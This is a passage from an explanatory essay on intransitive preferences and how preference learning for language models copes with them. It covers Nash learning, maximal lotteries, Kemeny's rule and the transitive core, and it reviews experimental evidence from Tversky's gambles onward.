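Here p(π over π′) is the probability that a person prefers a response drawn from π to one drawn from π′. This turns the problem into a game between two players who each choose a policy and want the person to prefer their response. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing policy. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) notes that the minimax theorem, a basic result about such games, guarantees a best lottery for anyone with Fishburn's kind of utility, even if their preferences are cyclic.

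In the running example, the person chooses C over A 60% of the time, so always picking A loses to always picking C. Similarly, C loses to B, and B loses to A. The solution must therefore mix all three options, and each option must break even against the mixture. If one did better, a rival could beat the mixture by always picking it.

1. A beats B by 0.20 more than an even split and loses to C by 0.10. It breaks even if 0.20 × share of B = 0.10 × share of C, so C must appear twice as often as B.
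2. B beats C by 0.05 and loses to A by 0.20. It breaks even if 0.05 × share of C = 0.20 × share of A, so C must appear four times as often as A.
3. The shares must add up to 1, which gives A 1/7, B 2/7 and C 4/7.

The policy now picks A, the Bradley-Terry favourite, least often. A beats B so easily that picking A occasionally is enough to keep the policy from losing to B more than half the time. The mixture gives the same protection against every other rival. The benefit is modest here, since always picking C would still win 45% of the time against C's strongest rival.

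Training a language model this way has a complication. If the model keeps learning to beat its latest version, it may chase the cycle forever, from A to C to B and back to A. Munos and colleagues have it compete against a blend of its current and original versions instead, and prove for a simplified setting that this settles down. They also penalise the model for drifting from where it started. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, give the equation for the resulting policy:

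new probability of a response ∝ starting probability × exp(its chance of beating the new policy / penalty strength)

With equal starting probabilities and a penalty strength of 0.1, this gives A 34%, B 22% and C 44%. As the penalty shrinks, the policy approaches the shares of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7.

### Maximal lotteries

The voting theorists Germain Kreweras (1965) and Fishburn (1984) described this solution long before anyone applied it to language models, and they called it a maximal lottery. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also calls it the von Neumann winner.

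*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* explains that if one option beats every other by a majority, the maximal lottery always picks it. The method therefore randomises only when no such option exists. In the earlier example of five people and three colours, the lottery picks blue instead of red because blue beats both of the other colours.

Maximal lotteries also handle near-copies well. Suppose we add to the running example a fourth option almost identical to C, so that the person chooses between the two at random and treats them alike in other comparisons. C now wins more comparisons in total than A, and Bradley-Terry ranks C first instead of A. In the maximal lottery, A and B keep their shares, and C and its copy split C's original share of 4/7.

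### Answers that change at random

A person may reasonably object to a system that answers by lottery. In the running example, the system would offer B two times out of seven, although the person chose A over B 14 times out of 20. This hardly matters when choosing a joke, but someone asking which of three treatments to have would not want the answer to depend on chance.

Defenders can reply that any fixed answer is also open to objection, because the person prefers another option to it. Language models already choose their words partly at random, so varied answers would not be new. If only two options are available, the system can offer the one the person prefers, without a lottery.

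We can't infer what a person would choose from all three options from their choices between pairs. If their preference depends on what else is on offer, they might have a clear favourite when they see all three together. For one person making one decision, asking them to choose from all three is better than drawing lots. The lottery makes more sense for a system that has to answer many people without consulting each of them.

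In an example from Munos and colleagues, three types of people each care about a different pair of responses and are indifferent about the other pairs, which makes the population's overall preference cyclic. Suppose the types make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population. A system that maximises a Bradley-Terry reward always gives the same response, and a slight change in these shares can make it switch to another. The maximal lottery gives the three responses with probabilities of 34%, 34% and 32%, which change smoothly as the shares do.

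That stability depends on the cycle. Kim and colleagues point out that when there are only two responses, the method always picks the one the majority prefers, however small the majority, just as RLHF does. The same can happen when a cycle is weak. If the person in the running example had chosen C over B two more times, C would have beaten both of the others, and its share would have risen from 57% to 100%.

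Kim and colleagues also report that maximal lotteries are not monotonic, so an option can lose probability by becoming more popular. If the person chose A over B 80% of the time instead of 70%, the shares of A, B and C would be 1/9, 2/9 and 6/9. A's share would fall from 14% to 11%, while C's would rise. This happens because the policy is designed to avoid defeat by any rival. But it is a strange response to someone who has shown a stronger preference for A, and it counts against using the method to serve one person.

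### How much better one option is

A utility function can represent how much better one option is than another, as well as which is better. A learner needs to know how much better to decide whether a better response is worth a longer wait, or whether a small chance of a terrible outcome outweighs a likely improvement. Differences in utility must sum to zero when a person returns to the option they started with, but the strengths of preference in a cycle don't. When the person goes from B to A, from A to C, and from C back to B, each step is a gain in log-odds, and the gains total 1.45.

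Fishburn's function partly answers this objection, because it lets strengths of preference count when the person compares lotteries. But these strengths are hard to find. Nash learning uses the probability that one response beats another, which may not reveal strength, since a person may choose one option over another every time while caring very little. Horwitz and colleagues observe that a response some people love and others hate can look the same, on average, as one that everybody finds acceptable. A policy that usually wins but occasionally does serious harm can look the same as one that never does serious harm. In the earlier example of the college grant, Nash learning would leave the grant out, just as Bradley-Terry does.

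The objection is therefore stronger against comparisons as a source of data than against cyclic preferences as such.

Some researchers have tried to fix the method. Horwitz and colleagues replace the average with a measure that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, and report better safety with no statistically significant drop in how often people prefer the responses. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, use maximal lotteries to choose between language models. They find that the lottery can favour models that do very badly on certain tasks or for certain groups of users, so they choose the lottery that does best in the worst plausible case. Both fixes protect people who get bad results even when the average is good, but neither gives the learner a scale for comparing a better response with a longer wait.

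### Noise that looks like a preference

A model that can represent any cycle can also fit one that arose by chance. In the running example, two score differences and one cyclic number will always fit the three proportions exactly. The estimate of 0.48 for the cyclic part has a standard error of about 0.27, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to 1.01. A learner that uses 0.48 without accounting for this uncertainty may treat a few careless answers as a feature of the person's values.

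The risk grows with the number of options. Ten options form 45 pairs. Their scores account for only nine independent differences, which leaves 36 numbers for the cyclic part to fit. Short vectors limit this, but they don't identify which cycles are real.

Keeping the cyclic part separate, as the hybrid model does, lets a developer shrink that part towards zero unless it improves predictions of choices the model hasn't seen. If the cycle is noise, the model then behaves much like Bradley-Terry.

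Response times can also help check whether noise caused a cycle. People are slowest on close choices, where they also make the most mistakes, so a cycle caused by noise should tend to include at least one slow choice. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues turn this idea into a test that works for any shape of noise that averages to zero, provided that stronger preferences lead to faster choices. They report that some cycles in two existing datasets pass it. The table of sixty choices contains no response times, so a learner would have to collect them, or ask the same questions many more times, before treating the 0.48 as something the person wants.

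## The view that a rule should extract the consistent part of the choices

Each method so far depends on a guess about what caused the cycle, and the sixty choices are too few to show which guess is right. A learner without a trusted model of people's errors could instead apply a fixed rule to the choices. A football league does something similar when it decides before the season how to separate teams that finish level. The league doesn't need to know why the teams beat one another in a circle, but everyone must be able to check in advance what the rule will do.

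A rule that returns a full order must contradict some of the person's choices. A more cautious rule returns a partial order, which ranks only the pairs on which the choices are consistent.

### The order that contradicts the fewest choices

In 1959, John Kemeny proposed the best-known rule for full orders, which picks the order that contradicts the fewest choices. Three options have only six possible orders to check.

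| Order | Choices matched, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| C, A, B | 12 + 14 + 9 = 35 |
| A, B, C | 14 + 11 + 8 = 33 |
| A, C, B | 8 + 9 + 14 = 31 |
| B, C, A | 11 + 12 + 6 = 29 |
| C, B, A | 9 + 6 + 12 = 27 |
| B, A, C | 6 + 8 + 11 = 25 |

Kemeny's rule therefore returns C, A, B. The Bradley-Terry order, A, C, B, comes third.

*Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (Peters, 2026) describes an equivalent procedure that uses only the majorities. Each pair gets an arrow from the winner to the loser, weighted by the margin of victory. Here the arrow from A to B has weight 8, C to A has 4, and B to C has 2. Reversing the lightest arrow breaks the cycle and leaves the ranking C, A, B. With more options, the arrows can form many overlapping cycles, and the learner needs the set of arrows with the lowest total weight whose reversal breaks every cycle.

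If one option beats every other by a majority, Kemeny's rule always puts it first, because moving that option to the front of an order can only increase the number of matching choices. Ranking by total wins doesn't always do this. In the earlier example of five people and three colours, it put red first, while Kemeny's rule puts blue first, as three of the five people do.

*k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting with a Constant Number* (2017) contrasts Kemeny's rule with Slater's, which ignores the margins and reverses as few arrows as possible. Without the margins, Slater's rule can't separate C, A, B from A, B, C or B, C, A, since each reverses one arrow. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, extend the idea of a closest order to larger menus. For each choice, they count how many options in the menu the order places above the one the person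 took. When every menu is a pair, the closest order is the same as under Kemeny's rule.

The noise view also gives the ranking C, A, B, assuming the same slip rate for every question. Someone who rejects that assumption can still justify using Kemeny's rule because it overrules as few of the person's answers as possible.

### The cost of an exact answer

Checking every order soon becomes impractical, since 20 options have about 2.4 quintillion orders. Kemeny's rule is NP-hard to compute, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. As Peters recounts, researchers proved the problem NP-hard in 1989 and later asked how few rankings make it hard. Two rankings are easy to combine, because each is already a best answer. Researchers proved that the problem is hard for every even number of rankings from four up and every odd number from seven up.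 Three and five remained open until July 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, found proofs for both. Peters simplified the proof for three with more help from AI models. The problem is also hard when one person compares every pair just once.

In *Cycles and Intractability in a Large Class of Aggregation Rules*, Zwicker (2016) traces the computational difficulty to the cyclic part of the data. Without cycles, the learner only has to sort the options. Even with cycles, a computer can check every order of five or six options almost instantly, so the difficulty matters mainly for long lists.

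Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, use a shortcut to train language models on another model's judgements. The judging model compares every pair of responses to a prompt. The program puts any response with no losses at the front and any with no wins at the back. If neither exists, it puts the response with the most wins minus losses at the front. It then repeats these steps with the rest. It discards the judgements that contradict the final order and rewards each response by its remaining wins minus its remaining losses. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) applies the same shortcut to the combined judgements of several models.

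On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the two models that Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained scored 52.9 and 52.5. The best alternatives scored 52.0 and 51.9. These gaps are smaller than the reported uncertainties of about one point, though their method had the best average rank across seven measures.

When the only comparisons form a three-way cycle, each response has one win and one loss, so the shortcut must pick the first one arbitrarily. It then discards one judgement and gives the three responses rewards of 1, 0 and −1, whereas counting wins would have given them equal rewards. The researchers assume that cycles come mainly from random errors, but even if they are right, a language model shouldn't be trained to prefer one of these responses to another because of a tie-break.

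### Proposals for repairing a person's preferences

The pseudonymous writer niplav proposes a similar rule in *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, a post on the forum LessWrong. This rule also allows for missing comparisons. It represents a person's preferences as arrows between options, with no arrow between two options the person can't compare. It then looks for the full ranking that can be reached by adding or deleting the fewest arrows.

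A three-way cycle on its own has three nearest rankings, each two edits away. Ties like this are common. Among random sets of preferences over four options, niplav found about 3.4 equally near rankings on average, and the average seemed to rise with the number of options. The program also checks every possible order, so it is practical only for very small sets of options.

Commenters on the proposal suggest that people's meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about which of their preferences to keep, should help to decide. The rule could include them by penalizing some edits more than others. This would break many of the ties and give the person a reason to accept the result. But the learner would first have to find out the meta-preferences, which could also form cycles.

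Fitting scores can also repair a cycle that affects only part of a ranking. Suppose a person ranks five options consistently, except that the middle three form a cycle. Because Bradley-Terry ranks options by total wins, it keeps the top and bottom options in place and gives the middle three equal scores. In an informal experiment, a small neural network trained on comparisons containing a cycle still learned roughly the right utilities for the whole list, but it moved the scores of options near the cycle closer together. Closer scores are sensible if the person confuses those options because they are about equally good, but misleading if the person repeats the same cycle every time, like the gambler who ignores small differences.

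### The transitive core

Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, takes the more cautious approach. The transitive core ranks x at least as high as y when two conditions hold for every option z:

- If the person finds z at least as good as x, they also find z at least as good as y.
- If the person finds y at least as good as z, they also find x at least as good as z.

When the person always has a strict preference, the learner accepts a choice of x over y unless the person also chose y over z and z over x for some third option z, forming a cycle.

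Nishimura proves that, if the person has compared every pair, this is the only rule that satisfies six axioms:

- Prudence: the rule never ranks x at least as high as y if the person strictly preferred y.
- Respect for uncontested choices: if x over y belongs to no cycle, the rule accepts it.
- Neutrality: renaming the options doesn't change the result.
- Inversion: reversing all the person's preferences reverses the inferred ranking.
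- Downward consistency: if the rule ranks x over y using many options, it still does so after some of the others are gone.
- Upward consistency: if the rule ranks x over y in every group of three that contains them, it does so for the full set.

Suppose the learner treats each majority in the running example as a preference, so that A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. For each of these preferences, the third option completes a cycle, so the transitive core ranks nothing. No rule that treats the options alike could justify ranking one above another from the cycle alone, since each option beats one and loses to one. Kemeny's rule could choose an order only because it also used the margins.

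Adding a fourth option, D, can give the rule something to rank.

| Results for D | What the transitive core ranks |
|---|---|
| D beats A, B and C | D above the other three |
| D loses to A, B and C | The other three above D |
| D loses to A and B but beats C | B above D |

In the last case, all six choices belong to some cycle, even B over D, which is part of the cycle A over B, B over D, D over C, C over A. A learner that discarded every choice in a cycle would have nothing left. The transitive core keeps B over D because neither A nor C forms a three-way cycle with B and D. If all the margins were equal, Kemeny's rule would reverse only C over A and return the full order A, B, D, C. This order is more useful if C over A was a slip, but the transitive core doesn't rely on that assumption.

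The transitive core is more informative when people can say they see no difference between two options. Suppose someone wants the heaviest of three gold coins, weighing 100, 105 and 110 grams, and can detect a difference of 10 grams but not 5. They say the first two coins are equal and the last two are equal, but they prefer the 110-gram coin to the 100-gram one. The transitive core ranks all three correctly. For example, it ranks the 105-gram coin above the 100-gram one because the person can tell the 110-gram coin from the 100-gram coin but not from the 105-gram coin. The learner would have lost this information if it had forced the person to pick a coin each time.

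### Never chosen when the other is available

Nishimura tries to infer a true preference behind the choices. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, instead treat the choices themselves as the guide to what is good for a person. They rank x above y if the person never chooses y when x is available.

This criterion can't produce a cycle if the learner has seen choices from every menu. Suppose it ranked A above B, B above C, and C above A. If the person were offered all three, A would rule out choosing B, B would rule out C, and C would rule out A. But the person must choose something, so at least one of the rankings has to be wrong.

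If the learner has seen only choices between pairs, the proof doesn't apply and the criterion reproduces the cycle. Suppose the person in the running example always followed the majority choices, and the learner then offers all three options at once. If the person picks A, the criterion still ranks A above B and B above C, but it no longer ranks C above A, because the person has now chosen A when C was available. If the person picks B or C instead, the criterion drops the comparison that option had lost.

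Bernheim and Rangel also prove that this criterion never ranks another option in a menu above the one the person picked from it. Any other rule with this property ranks only pairs that this criterion also ranks. Kemeny's rule lacks the property, since it ranks C above B although the person usually chose B.

A criterion that respects every choice can leave important questions open. Bernheim and Rangel describe someone who takes strawberry jam when one other flavour is available, but takes nothing when there are thirty. Either strawberry jam or nothing could be best for this person, so the criterion leaves them unranked. A researcher could exclude the choice from thirty flavours as too confusing to be a good guide, but that adds another assumption about which choices are mistakes. Bernheim and Rangel allow such exclusions but want researchers to state and justify them.

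### The rational core

Choices between gambles can be inconsistent in another way. Suppose someone prefers a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second choice is the first with a 75% chance of winning nothing added to both options. Under the independence axiom of expected utility theory, adding the same chance of the same outcome to both gambles shouldn't change which one the person prefers.

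Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok (2018), in *The Rational Core of Preference Relations*, look for the preferences that a person could hold with confidence. Their rational core is the largest part of the person's preferences that is transitive, satisfies the independence axiom, and fits with the rest. Fitting requires, for example, that if someone prefers p to q and confidently prefers q to r, they also prefer p to r, though perhaps without confidence.

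The learner can find the rational core by taking the transitive core and then removing comparisons that fail the independence axiom. This would leave the certain $3,000 and the 80% chance of $4,000 unranked. In the running example, the transitive core is already empty, so the rational core ranks nothing.

Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok prove, under a mild assumption, that the rational core can't contain a preference reversal, in which someone chooses one gamble over another but puts a higher price on the one they rejected. They suggest that reversals come from comparisons people are unsure about. But the proof concerns preferences that are defined as confident. A researcher would still have to ask people how sure they were, since someone can be quite certain of two conflicting preferences.

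### How much depends on the questions

Kemeny's order can depend on a single answer. If the person had chosen A instead of C one more time, the orders C, A, B and A, B, C would tie with 34 matches each, so C could come either first or last.

The order also depends on how often the learner asks each question. Suppose the learner had offered B and C 100 times instead of 20, and the person had still chosen B 55% of the time. The margin for B over C would rise from 2 to 10, so C over A would have the smallest margin. Kemeny's rule would then return A, B, C, moving C from first to last even though the person's preferences hadn't changed. Using proportions instead of counts would prevent this, but then one answer would count as much as a hundred identical answers.

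One missing answer can prevent the transitive core from ranking anything. Suppose a person chose A over B and B over C, and nobody asked about A and C. These answers contain no cycle, yet the rule ranks nothing, because it requires A to beat everything that B beats. Nishimura acknowledges this weakness and shows that no rule can satisfy all six axioms if some comparisons are missing. This matters for language models because developers rarely collect comparisons for every pair of responses.

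Random slips can also stop Bernheim and Rangel's criterion from ranking options. In the running example, the person chose each option over each of the others at least six times, so the criterion would rank nothing even if the majorities formed no cycle. Suppose someone truly prefers one option to another but slips 10% of the time. The chance that they have never slipped is 12% after 20 choices and less than one in 30,000 after 100. More data therefore makes the criterion less informative. The learner could ignore rare choices, but deciding how rare they must be requires a model of error, which this view was meant to avoid.

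The transitive core also depends on how the learner treats mixed answers. Nishimura suggests that if someone sometimes chooses one option and sometimes the other, the learner should treat the two as equally good. The person in the running example would then be indifferent among all three options, whereas using the majority choice from each pair leaves all three unranked. The axioms don't determine which reading is right.

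### How much stays unranked in real data

The strict rules would be of little use if they usually ranked nothing. Bouacida and Martin (2020), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, tested them on choices by students and grocery shoppers. In the experiment, 102 students chose between plans that paid €48 in instalments over nine months. The plans came in two groups of four, and the students chose from every menu within each group. The choices of 54 students contained cycles. For these students, Bernheim and Rangel's criterion still ranked 80% of the pairs on average, and the transitive core ranked 76%.

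The grocery data covered ten years of purchases by 1,193 people living alone. Everyone's purchases contained cycles, but the two rules ranked about 99% and 98.5% of the pairs of shopping baskets. The transitive core never produced cycles, but Bernheim and Rangel's criterion did for 19% of the shoppers, because the researchers hadn't seen choices from every possible menu.

These results answer the worry that the rules almost never rank anything, but they may not carry over to cycles like the one in the running example. Bouacida and Martin also count it as a cycle when someone chooses x over y from one menu and y over x from another, and a few such reversals can leave most other pairs unaffected. Differences in spending also help the rules rank grocery baskets. Someone who buys an expensive basket when they could have bought a cheap one counts as preferring the expensive basket, and that preference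 is hard to contradict if they can't afford the expensive basket whenever they buy the cheap one.

The rules also do much worse than average for some people. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion ranked at most half of the pairs for 9% of the students with cycles, and the transitive core did so for 13%.

### Acting on an incomplete ranking

An incomplete ranking can still exclude bad options. *Preference Structures* (Nishimura and Ok, 2018) proposes a way to choose when a person is confident about only some comparisons. The learner first removes every option that the person confidently ranks below another on the menu. It then uses the person's less certain preferences to choose among the rest, and keeps all the members of a cycle if none of the other remaining options beats them. If A, B and C form a cycle and each beats D, the learner removes D and allows any of the other three.

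Training can leave comparisons out too. *Beyond Pairs* (2026) describes a method that trains a language model on a preference graph that has no cycles. Responses can share a level in the graph, and the method does not compare responses on the same level. A developer could therefore teach a model to avoid D without teaching it an invented order for A, B and C.

Critics can reasonably object that this gives no guidance where the person most needs it. Hearing that all three treatments are acceptable would help a patient no more than a lottery. Defenders can reply that the learner can use an unranked pair to decide what to ask next. Under Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, one choice from all three options would be enough to break a consistent cycle. When a decision has serious consequences, it is much better to ask an extra question than to follow a ranking that the person never expressed.

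Until the learner has an answer, it shouldn't treat unranked options as equally good. If two treatments were equally good, a small discount on one would lead the person to choose it, but a person torn between different side effects may remain just as torn after the discount. When the learner can't ask and has to act, it can favour an option that the person can easily reverse later.

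## Whether one person's cycles exceed noise

A rule that extracts the consistent part of someone's choices works whatever caused the cycles. The noise, mixture and cyclic views each give a different cause, and researchers can partly settle which is right by asking one person the same questions many times. If cycles come only from slips or from shifts between orderings, the same cycle should recur no more often than these would produce.

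### Tversky's eight students

Regenwetter and colleagues list Kenneth May's 1954 study among the many in which people compared each pair of options once and the researcher counted the cycles. These counts are hard to interpret because the number of cycles a single slip creates depends on which pair it affects. Suppose someone prefers larger numbers to smaller ones and compares every pair from 0 to 101. If their only mistake is choosing 0 over 2, their choices contain one three-way cycle, but if it is choosing 0 over 101, they contain a hundred.

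Amos Tversky's 1969 experiment repeated each question instead. He used five gambles, shown here with prizes that Regenwetter and colleagues converted to 2007 dollars.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $28.00 | $8.17 |
| b | 8/24 | $26.60 | $8.87 |
| c | 9/24 | $25.20 | $9.45 |
| d | 10/24 | $23.80 | $9.92 |
| e | 11/24 | $22.40 | $10.27 |

Neighbouring gambles differ by only about four percentage points in the chance of winning. Someone who ignores differences that small will choose the larger prize in each neighbouring pair, yet choose e over a because e has the better chance of winning.

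*Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) describes how Tversky selected and tested his participants. In a pretest, 18 students chose three times between each pair of neighbouring gambles and between the two extremes, a and e. He kept the eight who usually chose the gamble with the larger prize in most neighbouring pairs and the one with the better chance of winning in the extreme pair. Over five weekly sessions, these eight chose 20 times on each of the ten possible pairs, with other choices mixed in so they would not remember their earlier answers. At the end of each session, they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

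Tversky reported that five of the eight participants violated weak stochastic transitivity, meaning that each person's majority choices formed a cycle too pronounced to attribute to chance.

### Iverson and Falmagne's correction

In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne found that Tversky had compared his test statistic with the wrong distribution. Weak stochastic transitivity sets limits on probabilities, such as "at least one half". Suppose a person's true probability of choosing A is exactly one half. In about half of experiments, they will choose A at least that often, and the misfit will be zero. The standard chi-square distribution doesn't allow for so many zeros. The correct distribution is a weighted mixture of chi-square distributions, and the weights depend on which limits are close to the person's choices.

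With the corrected test, only one of the eight students still showed a significant violation. The correction was conservative, and Ranyard and colleagues found three significant violations using more accurate methods developed later.

Few researchers noticed the correction. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of the correction. They counted at least 110 studies published after 1985 that still cited Tversky as having demonstrated violations of transitivity or of rational choice.

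### Testing the triangle inequality

Regenwetter and colleagues object to weak stochastic transitivity as a test because someone who switches between transitive orderings can fail it. They test the triangle inequality instead. Five gambles give 20 versions of this inequality, which they test together.

Six of Tversky's eight students violated at least one of the 20 inequalities, but only one student's violations were statistically significant. Another student violated six, but by such small amounts that the result could easily be chance (p = 0.34). A student who violated only one had a lower p-value (0.20), so the number of violations is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence.

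They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student chose 20 times between the gambles in every pair from three sets. One set was an updated version of Tversky's, another had gambles with equal average winnings, and the third offered prizes such as sandwiches and movie rentals. This gave 54 results, one per student for each set. The figures listed for each student show that the choices satisfied every inequality outright in 36 of the 54, although the paper's discussion gives the number as 23. Only two results violated the inequalities significantly, slightly fewer than expected by chance at the 5% level.

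The two violations both came from the same student, one with each set of money gambles, and both had p-values below 0.01. If all 18 students had chosen from transitive orderings, a coincidence like that would happen in at most about one experiment in 200. That student may really have been intransitive, although Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that the violations are no more common than chance would make them.

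The researchers also estimated how often their test would detect a violation by picking 1,000 combinations of choice probabilities at random from those that break the inequalities. The test rejected transitivity for 77% of them, which suggests it would detect most large violations. However, it would not reject a cycle like the one in the running example, even with unlimited data, because that cycle satisfies the inequalities.

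The results for other species were less clear. When Regenwetter and colleagues applied the test to a 2001 experiment on 12 birds, four violated the inequalities significantly.

### What totals can hide

Birnbaum agrees with Regenwetter and colleagues that the evidence against transitivity is "underwhelming", but he objects to their test. Suppose someone answers three questions in each of 100 rounds. In 66 rounds they choose A over B, B over C and C over A, and in the other 34 they choose the opposite cycle. Adding their rates of choosing A over B and B over C, then subtracting their rate of choosing A over C, gives 0.66 + 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.98. This is below the test's limit of 1, so they pass even though their choices were cyclic in every round.

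The test can also make the opposite mistake. Bob's adviser's proportions of 90%, 90% and 70% violated the triangle inequality, but one fixed ranking could produce his choices if he slipped 10% of the time on each of the first two questions and 30% of the time on the third.

Birnbaum therefore compares complete patterns of answers from the same round, using his true-and-error model to estimate how often people answer by mistake. Nobody can do this for Tversky's students, because only the totals of their answers survive.

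Birnbaum also disputes the assumption that a person's answers are independent. In his *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (2021), 12 of 22 participants violated independence significantly, and 21 gave more similar answers in sessions that were closer together. People seem to keep a way of choosing for a while and then change it, instead of drawing a new ordering for each question.

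### Bayesian results from the same students

In 2014, Daniel Cavagnaro and Clintin Davis-Stober reanalysed Tversky's data with Bayes factors, which divide the probability of the data under one model by their probability under another. They compared models that obey each version of transitivity with a model that allows any choice probabilities. According to Ranyard and colleagues, Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober found strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for six of the eight students and against the triangle inequality for three.

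| Analysis of Tversky's eight students | Condition | Students who violated it |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky | Weak stochastic transitivity | 5 |
| Iverson and Falmagne | Weak stochastic transitivity | 1 |
| Ranyard and colleagues | Weak stochastic transitivity | 3 |
| Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober | Weak stochastic transitivity | 6 |
| Regenwetter and colleagues | Triangle inequality | 1 |
| Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober | Triangle inequality | 3 |

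Every row is based on the same set of student choices. The counts differ partly because a significance test compares the data with the transitive explanation that fits best, while a Bayes factor averages over all transitive explanations, including many that fit badly.

In the running example of sixty choices, the majority cycle disappears if the person's true probability of choosing B over C is 50% instead of the observed 55%. Results at least this far from transitivity would then occur about a third of the time, so a significance test would not reject transitivity. A Bayesian might start by treating all combinations of the three choice probabilities as equally likely, which gives a majority cycle a 25% chance. After the sixty choices, that chance rises to 52%.

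Bayesian analyses of four later versions of Tversky's experiment found strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for over 20% of participants, and against the triangle inequality for about a quarter. The threshold for strong evidence was a Bayes factor below 0.3, which means the data need only be a little over three times as probable under the unrestricted model. That is a low bar for concluding that someone's preferences are intransitive. At least one of the four experiments had also screened its participants as Tversky did.

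### Gambles designed to beat one another

David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna tried a different kind of gamble in 2018. One of their sets contained these three, each with three equally likely prizes in pounds:

- X pays 15, 15 or 3.
- Y pays 10 for certain.
- Z pays 27, 5 or 5.

If the gambles are played separately, X pays more than Y two times out of three, Y pays more than Z two times out of three, and Z pays more than X five times out of nine. Someone who always picks the gamble more likely to pay more will therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X.

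A hundred people answered the questions for 11 such sets twice. Some chose in the predicted cycle, but more chose in the opposite one, which regret theory can produce. Birnbaum reanalyzed the data, estimated that 11% of the true preference patterns followed the predicted cycle and 18% the opposite one, and found significant evidence of cycles in four of the 11 sets.

Those averages could mean that many people are occasionally intransitive or that a few people nearly always are. To find out which, Birnbaum gave the four sets with the most cycles to 24 students online. Each student saw every pair 60 times, twice in each of 30 short sessions. He excluded two who seemed to answer at random. Of the other 22, seven showed evidence of cyclic preferences that was significant at the 1% level, far more than chance would produce.

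One of the seven students followed the likelier-winner cycle an estimated 95% of the time. Another followed it on 110 of 120 occasions for two of the sets, but followed a consistent ranking on 113 of 120 occasions for the other two. A third mixed several patterns for 21 sessions, then followed the cycle every time in the last eight. This student's totals satisfied the triangle inequality for every set, so Regenwetter and colleagues' method would not have detected the change.

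People who repeat a cycle this reliably are the best evidence that some individuals' cycles exceed noise. Neither independent errors nor a mixture of transitive orderings can plausibly explain their choices.

### How the cycles shrank in a larger sample

In *Dominance and transitivity*, Birnbaum (2023) tested the same four sets on 260 students and analysed the 220 who answered consistently enough. Each student saw every pair four times. He also let the slip rate depend on which option the person truly preferred, in case the simpler error model had misclassified slips as cyclic preferences.

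About 9% of the patterns in the students' first set of answers were cycles. Most of these cycles disappeared when the students answered the same questions again. Only 41 of 1,760 pairs of patterns showed the same cycle both times. After correcting for slips, Birnbaum estimated that about 3% of the true patterns were cyclic. Eight of the 220 students had a cycle as their most common pattern, and only three of those eight showed it more than five times out of 16.

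For these four sets of gambles, the estimated share of cyclic preferences was 44% in Butler and Pogrebna's data, 14% among Birnbaum's 22 students and 3% among his 220. Some of the drop from 44% to 14% was predictable, because Birnbaum had picked the sets that produced the most cycles, and extreme results tend to shrink when a study is repeated. The 14% also came from a small group in which a few people had a large effect on the average. The 3% is probably the best estimate for students choosing among gambles of this kind. Birnbaum grants that the 3% might be statistically significant but says a sceptic might find it too small to build a theory on.

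The same experiment gives a reason not to treat every stable choice as a preference. After correcting for slips, Birnbaum estimated that 18% of the students systematically chose a sure $8 over a gamble that paid $10, $9 or $8, even though the gamble could never pay less. He suggests that they were looking for the safe option without comparing the prizes. A similar shortcut could explain a stable cycle. Birnbaum showed each gamble's three prizes in coloured columns, and someone who picked the gamble with the higher prize in more columns would choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X every time.

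### Slow choices and fast choices

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use response times to separate preferences from noise, since a cycle caused by noise should usually include at least one slow choice.

They model each choice as a push towards one option. The push is the person's strength of preference plus noise that averages zero, and the stronger it is in either direction, the faster the person responds. They then check whether the person chose X at least as often as Y among all the choices made within any given time:

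p(chooses X within t) ≥ p(chooses Y within t), for every time t

If this holds, and X is strictly ahead for some t, the person must prefer X. The argument has three steps.

1. Choosing X within a given time means that the push towards X was stronger than a certain level.
2. Since X is never behind, pushes towards X above any level are at least as common as equally strong pushes towards Y.
3. The average push is therefore towards X. Because the noise averages zero, the average push is the person's preference.

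The noise can even differ in shape from one pair to the next. The method also allows for people who move between transitive orderings. Suppose someone slightly prefers C to A on two days out of three and strongly prefers A to C on the third. They choose C more often, but they choose A quickly on the third day. Among their fastest choices, A is more common than C, so the condition fails. More generally, if each day's strength of preference is a difference between two utilities, the average strength is a difference between average utilities, and such differences can't form a cycle.

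### What the response times showed

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two existing experiments on gambles. Davis-Stober, Brown and Cavagnaro had collected 960 choices from each of 60 people. Kalenscher and colleagues had collected 200 choices from each of 30 people, using five gambles much like Tversky's, while the people lay in a brain scanner.

In a rough check, a pair counted as fast if the person's average response time for it was below their median for all choices. On average, 54% of the majority cycles in Davis-Stober's data consisted only of fast pairs, as did 90% in Kalenscher's.

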